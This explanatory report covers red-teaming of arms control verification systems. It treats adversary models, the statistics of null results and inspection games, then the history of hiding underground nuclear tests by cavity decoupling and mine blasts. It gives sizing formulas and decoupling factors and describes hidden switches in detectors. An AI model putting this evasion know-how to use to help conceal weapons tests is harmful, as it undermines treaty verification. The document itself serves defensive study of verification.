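# Red-team tests of arms control and AI verification systems

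## What it means to red-team a verification system

An arms control agreement commits states to limit or give up certain weapons. A verification system is the set of declarations, inspections, instruments and records that one side uses to check whether the other is complying. A red team is a group that tries, with permission, to defeat such a system as a real cheater would, in order to find its weaknesses while they can still be fixed. Governments have run such tests, or similar ones, on nuclear inspections since the 1960s. More recently, researchers have begun to attack prototypes for verifying agreements about artificial intelligence.

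### One sealed container

Suppose a state has promised to dismantle a nuclear warhead. It shows a visiting inspector a sealed container and declares that the warhead is inside. The state is the *host*, the party whose facility, weapons or computers are being inspected. The *inspector* acts for the other side and must decide, without opening the container, whether the declaration is true.

Inspectors are not allowed to look inside the container for two reasons. The first is that the Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids nuclear-armed members to help other states build nuclear weapons. The UK takes this to rule out showing an inspector any design information, according to *Verification of Nuclear Weapon Dismantlement* (Anderson, Beach and colleagues, 2012), a review of Britain's research programme written for the scientists' organisation British Pugwash. The second reason is national secrecy rules.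 The inspector therefore never sees the contents or the full data from a radiation detector beside the container. The host may share only the answer to an agreed yes-or-no question, such as whether the plutonium inside exceeds a certain mass.

A system like this can fail in three ways. It may pass a container that holds a dummy, letting cheating go unnoticed. It may reject a container that holds exactly what the host declared, wrongly accusing an honest host. Or it may reach the right verdict but leak a weapon secret. The standard term for a fake that passes is a "false positive", and a genuine item that fails is a "false negative". *A Dictionary for Transparency* (Kouzes, 2001) defines both terms in a glossary for planned American monitoring of a Russian store of weapons material at Mayak. They are the reverse of the terms used for burglar alarms, because "positive" here means that the item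 has the attribute the host declared.

Verification systems are unusual to red-team, partly because who the attacker is depends on the failure. If cheating goes unnoticed, the host has beaten the system. If a secret leaks, someone on the inspector's side may have beaten it, and Anderson and colleagues note that the British programme assumes the visiting team includes at least one person of doubtful good faith. A false accusation requires no attacker, because a badly calibrated detector can cause one. An ordinary computer network has an owner and attackers, whereas a treaty instrument has two users who each regard the other as the possible attacker. Kouzes therefore lists two separate studies of an instrument's weak points, one for the host about leaks and one for the inspector about deception.

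### Five terms

*Authentication* is the inspector's check that equipment is genuine and gives accurate readings. For example, an inspector might give the detector a piece of plutonium known to be too light to pass the mass test and see whether the detector rejects it.

*Certification* is the host's check that the same equipment is safe and cannot give secrets away. Before allowing a detector near a warhead, the host might take it apart to look for a concealed transmitter. A US National Nuclear Security Administration report on fifteen years of joint work with Britain (NNSA, 2017) treats authentication and certification as paired needs. They conflict in practice because each side wants to be the last to handle the instrument in private.

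An *information barrier* is the hardware and procedure that measures a secret object but shows only an agreed result. *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015), a working paper by Norway and the United Kingdom on their joint research, describes a device that analyses the gamma rays from a plutonium sample and shows only whether the ratio of two plutonium isotopes clears a threshold.

*Chain of custody* is the unbroken record showing that nobody has swapped or altered an item or instrument. An inspector who puts a numbered tag and a seal on a container, and finds both intact months later, has reason to believe the contents are the same. NTI's *Resource Collection*, from the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative, explains that a seal must leave a permanent and unambiguous record if somebody gets in, but need not be strong enough to keep anyone out.

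*Managed access* means letting inspectors into a sensitive site while hiding what they are not allowed to see. In the British scheme that Anderson and colleagues describe, inspectors may enter the dismantlement room before and after the work, but not during it.

### What separates a red team from other tests

This report takes its working definition of red teaming from Sandia National Laboratories, an American nuclear weapons laboratory that also runs red teams for other agencies. *Red Teaming for Program Managers* (Robbins, Clem and colleagues, 2007), a Sandia course for officials who commission red teams, defines red teaming as assessment that is authorised, adversary-based and done for defensive purposes. Authorisation separates it from espionage. "Adversary-based" means the team takes on the motives, knowledge, skills and tools of one or more particular opponents. The defensive purpose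 means the findings go to people who can act on them.

Sandia defines a secure system as one that works as intended, and only as intended, even when an adversary tries to make it do otherwise. Whether a system meets this definition depends on the adversary, so the course asks every manager, "Secure from whom?" A detector used on the sealed container fails the first part of the definition if it passes a dummy, and the second if it also reveals the warhead's isotopic composition.

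A *functional test* is narrower. Kouzes describes it as checking that components work as designed and disclosed, which for a radiation monitor includes trying it on a set of test sources. This is necessary, but a host who plans to cheat will supply equipment that passes. The clearest example is a hidden switch, a concealed feature that lets an instrument work properly while the inspector calibrates and tests it, then changes it to a mode that accepts forbidden items. Ordinary functional tests can't find the switch if it stays off while they are run. It could be triggered by an operator's action, a sound, radiation from outside the box, or some property of the object being measured.

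An *audit* compares conduct with rules. The US Congress required audits of the programme that helped former Soviet states destroy and guard their weapons. For three years after each project, inspectors were to confirm that the equipment was in place and serving its purpose. A site could pass these audits even if every detector contained a hidden switch.

A *vulnerability assessment* comes closer. It is a systematic search for weaknesses that need not assume a particular attacker or complete an attack. Robbins and colleagues list it separately from red teaming, but the boundary is not sharp. Kouzes expects an inspector's vulnerability assessment to estimate the authentication team's chance of finding various sample hidden switches and spoofs (false inputs fed to a sensor or record so that it reports compliance). Building and planting those samples would turn the estimate into a red-team trial.

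A *training exercise* is meant to improve the skills of the people taking part. Starting in 2013, Norway and the United Kingdom, with King's College London, ran six mock inspections for students from universities in six countries, partly to give them experience and partly to study how confidence in an inspection grows or declines. Red teams can also train people, and Sandia lists training among the good reasons to hire one, but an exercise can succeed as training without showing how hard the system is to cheat.

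Many exercises described as red-teaming are role-plays in which nobody was told to cheat. In December 2010 British staff played the host at a nuclear weapons site in England, and Norwegian specialists played the inspectors. According to the two countries' working paper, the host team was told to put security first and to respond to requests rather than volunteer help. The paper mentions no instruction to divert or substitute anything. Slides from the UK government (2012) on the previous round, in 2008 and 2009, describe the host's task as demonstrating compliance in a "co-operative process". Exercises like these can expose an unworkable procedure, and the 2010 one showed that the inspectors could not work out which routes a host might have used to smuggle material away. But they cannot yield a detection rate, because the host does not try to cheat.

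### Commissioning a red team

Sandia's course breaks hiring a red team into four steps: deciding whether you need one, specifying what it should do, finding the right team, and planning how to use what it delivers.

As part of the first step, Robbins and colleagues advise against a red team where the operating environment is unknown, the problems are already plain, a successful attack would do little harm, or a compliance check would be enough. They also give a political reason to hold off, that the sponsor may not be ready for an extreme answer. This advice is hard to apply to verification of future treaties. The threat is real and the developers may well think more about function than about security, which both favour a red team, but the operating environment of an unsigned treaty is unknown.

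The second step partly gets around that problem, since the course distinguishes eight types of red teaming and some of them need no finished system. Design assurance works on prototypes or even early design documents. Analytical red teaming uses formal and mathematical methods to map an adversary's options, usually without field work. Penetration testing generally does need a working system, and it covers only what an attacker can do at one point in time. Operational red teaming pits an active opponent against the system in realistic conditions. The course warns that such teams usually have less time to prepare than real adversaries do, and this warning applies well beyond operational red teaming.

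The sponsor must also decide how much to tell the team. Free access to documents usually makes the work cheaper and makes it easier to imitate a sophisticated opponent. Withholding them may better model an opponent who would also lack that information. For treaty verification, giving access seems fairly clearly better, because the opponent of most concern is a government that owns the building and may have supplied the instruments. A team without the floor plan would not simulate that opponent.

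The third step, choosing the team, largely involves asking how it reproduces the behaviour of a particular adversary, whether another team could repeat its results, and whether it has a conflict of interest with the programme it will attack. Independence matters because developers tend to find the faults they were already looking for. The fourth step concerns what the sponsor has to work with after the test. An attack plan lets the sponsor replay an attack against a proposed fix, which a verdict of "secure" or "insecure" does not.

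### The adversary model

A red team first needs a description of the opponent it will imitate. This description, called the *adversary model*, covers the cheater's assumed goals, knowledge, access, time, money and tolerance of being caught. *Information Design Assurance Red Team*, a Sandia National Laboratories fact sheet on the laboratory's own team, separates measurable capabilities, such as knowledge, access and resources, from intangibles such as motivation and risk tolerance.

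Duggan, Thomas and colleagues (2007), in *Categorizing Threat*, turned the same idea into a scale of eight levels. A level 1 attacker has hundreds of technical staff, years or decades to prepare, expert knowledge, and the ability to put someone inside the target with unlimited access. A level 8 attacker is one person or a few, with days or weeks to prepare, novice skills and no means of getting inside. They treat money as a multiplier that can strengthen other attributes, but it does not set the level, because currencies change in value and a budget is hard to translate into capability. Using money to hire help can also make a group easier to notice.

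Duggan and colleagues do not label their levels "state" and "hacker", but the two ends give a fair idea of the distance between them.

| Part of the model | An ordinary hacker | A state cheating on an agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Theft, disruption or notoriety, often at whichever target is easiest | To keep a forbidden weapon or activity while appearing to comply |
| Knowledge | Public tools and modest skill | Expert staff, a research programme, and certainty about what is in the container |
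| Access | Starts outside and must break in | Owns the site and may supply the instruments |
| Time | Days to weeks | Years, including the gaps between inspections |
| Money | Little | Enough to hire specialists and build equipment for a single deception |
| Tolerance of being caught | Fears arrest, but can abandon one target for another | Varies: exposure may cost the state its agreement and its reputation |

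A host differs most from an ordinary hacker in its access. On the Sandia scale, high access means being able to place a member of the group inside a restricted system, and a host's own people already work there. Under the proposed plan for Mayak that Kouzes describes, Americans would have visited six times a year. Between visits, the monitoring equipment would have stood in a Russian building for about two months at a time, protected only by seals and sensors.

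The scale is least helpful for judging how willing an attacker is to risk being caught. Its most dangerous attackers have high "intensity", a readiness to accept any consequence, including imprisonment and death. That describes a terrorist group better than a government. A state may have every resource on the list and still be unwilling to risk exposure, and delegates to a workshop that Norway and the United Kingdom held in London in 2011 observed that a failed inspection regime could damage the host's international standing. A red team that ignores this risk will report attacks that few governments would dare to try, while one that assumes too much caution will leave out attacks that a desperate government might try.

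Red teams also have far fewer people and much less time than states do. In AFCEA's *Information Systems See Red*, an undated magazine interview, Ruth Duggan, the manager of Sandia's team, said that it concentrated on small nation-states rather than lone hackers. She said the team used the cost of an attack as a clue to who might mount it, and that a break-in costing $100,000 was unlikely to be the work of an individual. A typical team had three to five Sandia members and one to three people from the customer, and an analysis took eight to twelve weeks. The team could also call on more than 120 specialists elsewhere in the laboratory and on the customer's knowledge of its own system, which makes up some of the difference. Still, twelve weeks is a small fraction of the years allowed at the top of Sandia's own scale, which limits what anyone can conclude from a *null result*, a test in which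 the red team found no way to defeat the system.

The public evidence on how well verification holds up under attack comes from several kinds of work:

- studies of how a state might hide a nuclear test, some of them followed by real explosions to see whether the method works
- blind trials in which inspectors judge a mixture of real and fake weapons
- role-played inspections, at weapons plants and in the field
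- laboratory attacks on seals and on equipment that the host supplies
- public contests to break cryptographic standards, and paid bug hunts on secure hardware
- the first attacks on prototypes for checking agreements about AI

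## What a successful or failed attack proves

A red team that gets a dummy warhead past a detector has shown that a cheater can beat the detector, at least under the conditions of the test. A failed attack shows much less, because there may still be a weakness that the team could not find in a few weeks using only the permitted attacks. Herley (2016) argues in *Unfalsifiability of security claims* that people can observe that a system is insecure, but no observation can establish that it is secure, because security is a claim about what will never happen. Herley mentions using a six-character lowercase password at a large online retailer for fifteen years without incident, which does not show that the password is strong.

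The test conditions also matter when an attack succeeds. A team may have had the detector on a workbench for a month, while a real host would have to get around seals between inspectors' visits. The attack proves that the weakness exists, but not that a host could use it. The sponsor can find out by rerunning the attack under stricter conditions, which isn't possible for attacks nobody has thought of.

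Herley also argues that a single attack can refute the claim that a set of safeguards is sufficient, but nothing can refute the claim that a particular safeguard is necessary, because that would take a system known to be secure without it. Safeguards therefore tend to accumulate. In a treaty, this burdens the host, which has to certify and accept every added seal and measurement.

### Counting blind trials

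The easiest results to interpret come from blind trials. Suppose the organisers plant n fakes among the containers and the inspector catches them all. Call the chance that any one fake slips through the miss rate, m. If m is the same each time and the trials are independent, the chance of a perfect score is (1 − m)^n. The conventional 95% upper limit is the miss rate at which a perfect score would be a one-in-twenty fluke. Setting (1 − m)^n equal to 0.05 and solving gives

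m = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so for larger n the limit is close to 3/n. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended this shortcut to surgeons reporting no complications in series of more than 30 operations.

| Fakes planted, all caught | 95% upper limit on the miss rate | 3/n |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 30% |
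| 30 | 9.5% | 10% |
| 59 | 5% | 5.1% |
| 299 | 1% | 1% |

Even modest assurance requires these large numbers of trials, and few verification tests produce verdicts that can be counted, though a 1967 trial with fake weapons did. The assumption that trials are independent is also easy to break. If the organisers build three designs of dummy and present each one ten times, they have thirty measurements of only three designs. For estimating whether a new design would get through, n is closer to 3, which gives a limit of 63%.

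The limit also ignores everything known before the trial. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, show that adding a supposedly neutral starting assumption does not fix this. After ten trials with no failures, the upper limit can range from almost zero to 24%, depending on which standard "uninformative" assumption the analyst picks. Winkler and colleagues recommend using background knowledge instead and reporting the whole range of uncertainty.

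They also warn against choosing the pessimistic figure just to be safe. One author's newborn daughter tested positive for a rare metabolic disorder, after the same test had given about 13,000 correct negatives. The chance that she had the disorder was 1.8% with the 3/n limit as the false-alarm rate, and 5.3% with their best estimate of the rate. Similarly, an inspector who assumes the highest plausible false-alarm rate for an instrument will be too quick to dismiss a real alarm.

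### Average detection and worst-case detection

A cheater chooses how to cheat, but the calculation so far treats cheating as a random fault. Suppose a detector always catches nine kinds of dummy and never catches a tenth. If the organisers pick a kind at random for each trial, the detector catches 90% of the dummies on average. A host who knows about the tenth kind will use only that one, and the detector will catch none.

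If a detector always misses one of ten kinds of fake, a blind trial can easily fail to reveal it. With ten randomly chosen fakes, the detector still has a 35% chance of a perfect score. With thirty, the chance drops to 4%. But if the organisers never thought of that kind, the detector will get a perfect score however many trials they run. The 3/n limit applies to the mix of fakes in the trial, and a host that cheats may use a different mix.

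In *Applications of Inspection Games*, a survey of mathematical models of inspection, Avenhaus (2004) holds that an analyst must assume that violations are strategic. In testing, that means letting a red team search for the worst tactic instead of sampling tactics from a list. The strength of the evidence then depends on how well the team searched.

### How much a null result should change your mind

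Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, shows how much the quality of the search matters. If 100 of 200 verification systems have a flaw that a cheater could use, the chance that a given system is flawed is 50% before any test. A red team with a 30% chance of finding the flaw in a flawed system finds 30 flaws and reports nothing on the other 170 systems, 70 of which are flawed. After a null result, the chance of a flaw is therefore 70 in 170, or 41%. A team with a 90% chance of finding the flaw would leave 10 flawed systems among 110 null results, or 9%. In general, if p is the chance of a flaw before the test and d is the team's chance of finding it, the chance of a flaw after a null result is p(1 − d)/(1 − pd).

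So a report that the red team found no way in can be weak or strong evidence that the system is secure, depending on d. Sponsors rarely know d, but they know several things that determine it.

How much a failed attack proves depends partly on how many person-days the team spent. Suppose sixty person-days give a 30% chance of finding a given flaw, and each further sixty give the same chance if the earlier work missed it. Reaching a 90% chance would then take about 390 person-days. At the upper end, a typical analysis at Sandia has five staff working full-time for twelve weeks, or 300 person-days. Assuming a constant 30% is probably generous, because teams try their most promising ideas first. Access to designs also matters, because a team that spends half its time working out how the equipment functions has only half its person-days left for attacking it.

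Excluding attacks from a test weakens a null result more, because extra effort cannot make up for the exclusions. Take a team with a 90% chance of finding any flaw within its scope, and suppose that two-thirds of the plausible flaws lie outside it. The team's overall chance of finding a flaw is then 30%, so a null result lowers the probability of a flaw from 50% to 41%, rather than to the 9% it would reach if nothing were excluded. Even a perfect search within that scope could not bring it below 40%. Robbins and colleagues advise sponsors to avoid overly restrictive rules of engagement, yet exclusions are common, and paid bug hunts often rule out whole classes of attack.

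A team's skill is harder for a sponsor to judge from outside. *Red Team Methodology*, a web page on Sandia's approach, notes that a team may be able to imitate two of the adversaries a sponsor worries about but not the third. Even a capable team may not use its full range of skills in a given test, and the sponsor would not know without an adversary model and measurements of what the team did. A sponsor can estimate d directly by planting flaws and counting how many the team finds. This is well worth doing, but the planted flaws are limited to those the sponsor could imagine.

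How much a null result shows also depends on the starting probability. If the chance of a flaw was 90% beforehand, the two null results above would lower it only to 86% and 47%, respectively. Böhme (2024), in *Guarantees in Security*, argues that people must in general assume that any sufficiently large software system has exploitable flaws. For someone who accepts this, a null result cannot change whether they believe a flaw exists, so the useful questions are how many flaws remain and how hard they are to exploit.

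### Estimating the flaws that nobody found

Biologists use "capture-recapture" to estimate the size of animal populations they can't count directly. They catch some frogs in a pond, mark and release them, and later catch a second batch. The share of marked frogs in the second batch should roughly equal the share of the whole population that they marked at the start. If the first catch is n₁, the second is n₂, and m₂ of the second batch are marked, the population is about n₁ × n₂ / m₂. Geer (2015), in *The Undiscovered*, proposes estimating the number of flaws in software the same way, using three or more independent penetration tests of one target.

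Suppose two red teams each find ten weaknesses in the same monitoring system, and six appear on both lists. The simple formula estimates the total number of weaknesses as 10 × 10 / 6, or about 17. Geer recommends a corrected version, (10 + 1)(10 + 1)/(6 + 1) − 1, which gives about 16. Together the teams have found fourteen different weaknesses, so only two or three seem to remain undiscovered.

That conclusion assumes that the teams work independently, the system stays the same between tests, and every weakness is equally easy to find. The last assumption is the least plausible. Suppose the system has fifty weaknesses, ten of them easy to find and forty hard, and that each team finds an easy one 80% of the time and a hard one 5% of the time. On average, each team would find ten weaknesses, and six or seven would be on both lists. The teams' reports would look like the ones above, but about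 36 weaknesses would remain, most of them hard to find. A state with years to prepare is best placed to exploit these hard-to-find weaknesses.

Geer, citing a 1993 simulation study of design reviews, reports the advice to group flaws by difficulty and make a separate estimate for each group. This helps only if the reviewers' findings overlap within each group. Teams that share training and tools create a similar bias because they tend to find the same flaws, which makes the list look more complete than it is. When both teams find nothing, the method fails altogether, because the corrected formula gives zero however long they worked.

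A related method needs only one team. The team searches for a fixed time, removes what it finds, then searches again with the same effort. In Geer's example, the first hunt in a pond catches 78 frogs and the second catches 57. If each hunt catches the same fraction of the frogs present, the pond originally held about 290. If a red team searched a verification system this way, finding fewer flaws the second time would suggest that fixes are noticeably reducing the number left, while finding about as many would suggest that there are too many for a few fixes to make much difference.

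### Measuring the cost of an attack

If some attack always exists, it is more useful to ask what an attack requires than whether one is possible. Sandia National Laboratories' *Red Team Metrics* (2008) distinguishes counts of vulnerabilities, which leave out the ones nobody has found, from measures of the capability and commitment that a particular attack requires. These measures cover the knowledge needed to discover the attack, the work needed to develop it, the access needed to carry it out, and the time, stealth and personal risk involved. For example, a red team might report that fooling a detector took two physicists, six months of development and one unobserved night with the instrument. A treaty negotiator can compare those requirements with a particular state's resources and with the time between inspections.

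*Towards Operational Measures of Computer Security*, a paper that calls its approach tentative, treats a security breach as the counterpart of a system failure, so that analysts could measure security somewhat as engineers measure reliability. Engineers can often measure reliability over time, but time alone is a poor measure for attacks because a system can go years without being attacked. *A Quantitative Approach to Computer Security from a Dependability Perspective*, a thesis from Chalmers University in Sweden, takes up the suggestion of using the attacker's effort instead of time, and counts education, skill and experience as part of that effort.

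A successful attack shows that the system can be beaten with the resources the red team used, though a cleverer attacker may need fewer. A failed attack is weak evidence that beating the system takes at least roughly as many resources as the team used, and only for the kinds of attack the team was allowed to try.

A high market price is not good evidence that an attack was hard to develop. Ozment, in a Cambridge dissertation on software security, considers auctions as a way to measure how hard a vulnerability is to find. But Geer and Callas (2017), in *To Burn or Not to Burn*, quote the research organisation RAND's view that the price of a "zero-day" exploit, one that uses a flaw still unknown to the defenders, mostly reflects its value and scarcity, not the labour of making it.

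### Why null results age

A red team tests a system against the attacks known at the time. In 2013 researchers published a proof that seL4, the small core of an operating system, protected the confidentiality and integrity of information. Böhme puts the code at 8,700 lines and the proof at 200,000. The proof was much stronger evidence than any red team could supply. Four years later, other researchers described Spectre, an attack that works out secrets from tiny differences in how long a processor takes to run. The proof had not covered timing, so the confidentiality guarantee failed.

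Red teams also cannot rule out future attacks. Böhme notes that Manfred Paul successfully attacked all four major web browsers at a hacking contest in 2024, even though Google employs a dedicated red team that many consider the best in the world. Some candidate encryption schemes have survived years of public study before somebody broke them.

A failed attack becomes weaker evidence of security as new techniques appear. Suppose a thorough test has brought the chance of a usable flaw down to 9%. A technique that the team could not have tried then appears, with an independent 20% chance of exposing another flaw. The chance of a usable flaw is now 27%, even though the system hasn't changed. Treaty equipment is especially exposed to this problem because it may stay in service for many years, and any replacement has to be authenticated and certified again. Successful attacks keep more of their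 value because a sponsor can rerun them on every later version.

### Imperfect tests can still deter

No inspector can cover every tactic, but an inspector can deter cheating by catching it often enough that a state expects to do better by complying. Avenhaus gives a condition for this. Let g be what a state gains from undetected cheating and c what it loses if caught, both compared with complying. If there are no false alarms, the state does better by complying whenever the miss rate is below 1/(1 + g/c). If the gain equals the penalty, the inspector can miss almost half of all cheating and still deter it. If the gain is three times the penalty, the miss rate must stay below 25%. False alarms lower the allowable miss rate because they make complying less rewarding.

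The detector described earlier misses one of ten kinds of dummy. A host who can't tell which kind has a 10% chance of getting a dummy past it, and should comply unless the gain from cheating is more than nine times the penalty for being caught. If the host narrows the choice to two kinds, the chance rises to 50%, and cheating is worthwhile once the gain exceeds the penalty. A host who knows which kind gets through isn't deterred at all. How well an imperfect system deters cheating therefore depends heavily on what the host can learn about it.

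Hosts can learn a lot about a detector's blind spots. They can examine the equipment when they certify it, and a state could build a copy and run its own red team against it. Avenhaus describes a similar problem on Munich's public transport, where regular fare-dodgers often recognise ticket inspectors before the inspectors can check anyone. I therefore think keeping blind spots secret is weak protection over the life of a treaty.

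Randomness holds up better because the inspector can publish the odds and hide only the outcome. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) analyses an inspector who has fewer inspections than there are periods in which the host might cheat. With two periods, one inspection, and a penalty equal to the gain from cheating, the inspector's best plan is to inspect in the first period with a probability of one-third, and otherwise wait for the second. If the inspector commits to this plan in advance, the host complies for as long as an inspection remains. The host therefore complies in both periods two times in three, but is free to cheat in the second period if the inspector has used the only inspection in the first.

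Whether inspectors should reveal which tactics their checks cover depends on how many they can cover. Lazear's *Speeding, Tax Fraud, and Teaching to the Test* compares the choice to posting police on roads. When police are plentiful, or fines are high relative to the benefit of speeding, keeping their locations secret makes drivers obey the law everywhere. When police are few, it is better to announce where they are, so that at least nobody speeds there. By the same reasoning, an inspector with only a few reliable checks may do better to announce them, which closes off those tactics but leaves the others open.

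## Evasion scenarios for a nuclear test ban, on paper and in test explosions

In the summer of 1958, scientific experts met in Geneva to work out how to monitor a nuclear test ban. Underground tests posed especially complex problems, according to the National Security Archive, an American collection of declassified documents. *Concealment and Detection of Nuclear Tests Underground*, a once-secret appendix by the physicists Brown and Bethe, explained that a fully buried test gives off no electromagnetic signal and very little sound. The main clue is therefore the shaking of the ground, which seismometers can pick up.

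In March 1959 Albert Latter and three colleagues at RAND proposed weakening the shaking too, by firing the bomb in a large underground cavity, a method now called *decoupling*. In Sandia's terms this was analytical red teaming, aimed at a network that did not yet exist. Latter's group calculated that a large enough cavity in salt would make the seismic signal 300 times weaker than that of the same bomb packed into the volcanic rock of the Nevada test site. The network proposed at Geneva would not have detected even a 100-kiloton explosion set off this way. According to Latter (1960), in *Concealment of Underground Explosions*, a memo written under contract to the US Atomic Energy Commission, construction engineers thought it feasible to build cavities for explosions of that size.

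If seismometers could miss a test that large, a ban would have to rely more on inspectors visiting suspicious sites. The talks broke down first over the right to make such visits and then over their number, according to *The Containment of Underground Nuclear Explosions*. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, writes that by early 1963 the Soviet Union was offering three inspections a year and the United States wanted seven. The treaty signed that year did not ban underground tests. Decoupling was only part of the difficulty, because seismologists also could not always tell a test from an earthquake. But opponents of a ban could use decoupling as a strong argument if they made the most generous assumptions about what a cheater could build, while supporters could point to how hard decoupling would be. Daley thinks neither side's standard of proof followed from the science.

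### How a cavity muffles an explosion

In an ordinary underground test, the bomb sits tight against the rock. Much of its energy melts and permanently deforms the surrounding rock, and this sends out strong seismic waves. In a large air-filled cavity, most of the energy instead heats and compresses the air. If the air pushes on the walls gently enough, the rock responds *elastically*, springing back to its original shape.

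Rock resists squeezing well and stretching badly, so the aim is to keep the gas from pushing the walls apart. The usual rule, named after Latter, is that the pressure on the wall should be at most half the weight of the rock overhead:

P ≤ ½ρgh

Here ρ is the density of the rock, g is gravitational acceleration and h is the depth. For salt one kilometre down, with a density of about 2,200 kilograms per cubic metre, the limit is roughly 100 times atmospheric pressure. A 1-kiloton explosion in a cavity with a 25-metre radius produces about that pressure, according to *The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2012), a study by the National Research Council, the research arm of the US National Academies.

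The pressure depends on the energy released per cubic metre of cavity. Doubling the yield therefore requires double the volume, and since volume grows with the cube of the radius, the radius needed is

r = r₁ × Y^(1/3)

where Y is the yield in kilotons and r₁ is the radius needed for 1 kiloton. Estimates of r₁ at about one kilometre's depth run from 20 to 25 metres. An 8-kiloton test needs only twice the radius of a 1-kiloton test, but the builders still have to remove eight times as much rock.

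The *decoupling factor* is the strength of the seismic waves from a packed explosion divided by the strength of those from an explosion of the same yield in a cavity. With a factor of 70, a 1-kiloton test in a cavity produces seismic waves like those from a packed explosion of about 14 tons. Once the cavity is large enough for the rock to respond fully elastically, enlarging it does not increase the factor.

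Seismologists express the size of an explosion as a magnitude, m_b, which they calculate from waves that travel through the Earth's interior. For explosions in geologically stable regions the National Research Council uses

m_b = 4.45 + log₁₀(Y)

and for tectonically active regions, where the waves fade faster, it replaces 4.45 with 4.05. To allow for a cavity, divide Y by the decoupling factor first. A 1-kiloton explosion then gives these magnitudes:

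| How the 1-kiloton test is set up | Stable region | Active region |
|---|---|---|
| Packed in rock | 4.45 | 4.05 |
| Cavity, factor of 20 | 3.15 | 2.75 |
| Cavity, factor of 40 | 2.85 | 2.45 |
| Cavity, factor of 70 | 2.60 | 2.20 |

A cavity muffles low frequencies much better than high ones. Full decoupling reduces the signal from a 1-kiloton explosion by a factor of 70 at low frequencies, but only about 30 at 15 cycles per second and about 10 at 25. High frequencies die out over long distances, but stations nearer the source often record frequencies up to 20 cycles per second in most of Russia, around the Chinese and Indian test sites and throughout North Korea.

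### Trying it with real explosions

The first trials, named Cowboy, used chemical explosives. Experimenters fired charges of 9 to 900 kilograms in two spherical salt cavities, 3.7 and 9.1 metres across. Latter reported that the signal was about 120 times weaker than that of a packed shot in salt. He saw no conflict with the predicted factor of 300, because a packed shot in salt itself gave a signal two or three times weaker than one in Nevada rock. More surprisingly, when the team overloaded the smaller cavity with a charge that exceeded the elastic limit by a factor of 15, the cavity still cut the signal by a factor of 30. Latter concluded that a cheater needed no large margin of safety and could hide 20 kilotons in a cavity meant for one or two.

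The United States next tried a nuclear device, packed in a salt dome in Mississippi at a depth of about 830 metres. This 5.3-kiloton explosion, Salmon, took place on 22 October 1964 and left a roughly spherical cavity with a radius of about 17 metres. On 3 December 1966 the United States set off the 0.38-kiloton Sterling explosion inside that cavity. Seismologists compared the two explosions and got a decoupling factor of 72, give or take 8. A calculation just before the Sterling test had given about 125.

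The original report on Sterling put the signal's "corner frequency", above which a signal weakens quickly, near 10 cycles per second, a quarter of what simple theory predicted. *Sterling revisited* later traced this figure to a failure to account properly for background noise.

The Soviet Union ran a larger version at Azgir, in what is now Kazakhstan. In December 1971, a packed 64-kiloton explosion 987 metres down in a salt dome registered magnitude 6.06 and opened a cavity with an average diameter of 74 metres. In March 1976, Soviet scientists fired 8 to 10 kilotons in that cavity, which was too small for full decoupling at that yield. The second explosion registered magnitude 4.06, two units lower, so its seismic waves were 100 times weaker. Its smaller yield accounts for a factor of 6 to 8, which leaves a decoupling factor of 12 to 15.

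Azgir is strong evidence against Latter's claim about overloaded cavities. The National Research Council argues that in salt the decoupling factor drops steeply once the pressure on the wall exceeds the full weight of the overlying rock. Computer models adjusted to reproduce Sterling gave a factor of 50 to 65 for Azgir, roughly four times what distant stations measured. *Seismic decoupling with chemical and nuclear explosions in salt*, a simulation study from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, reports good agreement with both pairs of explosions, but the distant recordings do not support this for Azgir. Stations in Europe, Asia and as far away as Canada recorded the 1976 test well, and according to news reports at the time, analysts promptly identified it as decoupled. Kitov (2026), in *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020*, nevertheless writes that the cavity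 concealed it from observers outside the Soviet Union.

Decoupling works, though less well than its inventors calculated, and it needs a cavity sized to the bomb. The evidence is very limited. Sterling is the only nuclear explosion known to have been almost fully decoupled, and its yield was well under half a kiloton. A third candidate, the American Mill Yard test of 1985, took place in a small cavity in soft rock, and analysts still disagree on how much the cavity muffled the signal. Applying a factor of 70 to a 5-kiloton test means extrapolating from a single explosion less than a tenth that size. This is a problem for the inspector and perhaps a worse one for the cheater, who has to rely on the extrapolation in secret and succeed on the first attempt.

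### Hiding behind mine blasts and earthquakes

A country could claim that the digging and ground shaking from a secret nuclear test came from mining. American mines fire about 30 blasts of more than 50 tons every day. Several a month reach a kiloton, and some exceed ten kilotons. A 1-kiloton nuclear test might seem easy to mask with a 10-kiloton mine blast.

The difficulty is that mine blasts produce weak seismic signals for their size. Miners want to break rock, and shaking the ground wastes energy, so they split the charge into units, typically of less than 100 kilograms, and set them off one after another, a practice known as *ripple firing*. The largest blasts take tens of seconds. Because the waves from the units arrive in succession, they mostly don't add up, and the strongest wave is about as large as a single unit would produce. A survey of the former Soviet Union that the National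 Research Council cites found that mine blasts' signals were typically 30 to 100 times weaker than those of a single explosion of the same tonnage. By that ratio, a 1-kiloton mine blast has the signal of a 10- to 33-ton explosion.

A nuclear device releases its energy almost instantly, so its compressional waves (P-waves), which arrive first, stand out against the longer rumble of the mine blast. Surface blasting also sends low-frequency sound through the air, which a deeply buried explosion does not do in the same way, so analysts can compare the sound with the ground waves to estimate how much of the energy was released underground. A mine collapse could also be mistaken for a test, but analysts can recognise it because the surrounding rock moves inward, whereas an explosion pushes it outward.

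A 1993 study by Smith combined recordings of mine blasts with recordings of single explosions to find out how large an explosion a mine blast could hide. Smith concluded that a hidden shot should not exceed 10% of the total explosive. The biggest routine mine blasts reach about magnitude 3.9, which the National Research Council equates to a packed nuclear explosion of 200 to 600 tons, so the limit would be 20 to 60 tons. The summary of the same appendix gives a much looser limit of "a few hundred tons", probably because it takes a tenth of the chemical explosive instead of a tenth of the equivalent nuclear yield. The lower figure is more convincing because, by the formula above, 300 tons packed in stable rock would by itself register magnitude 3.9, the same as the biggest routine mine blasts.

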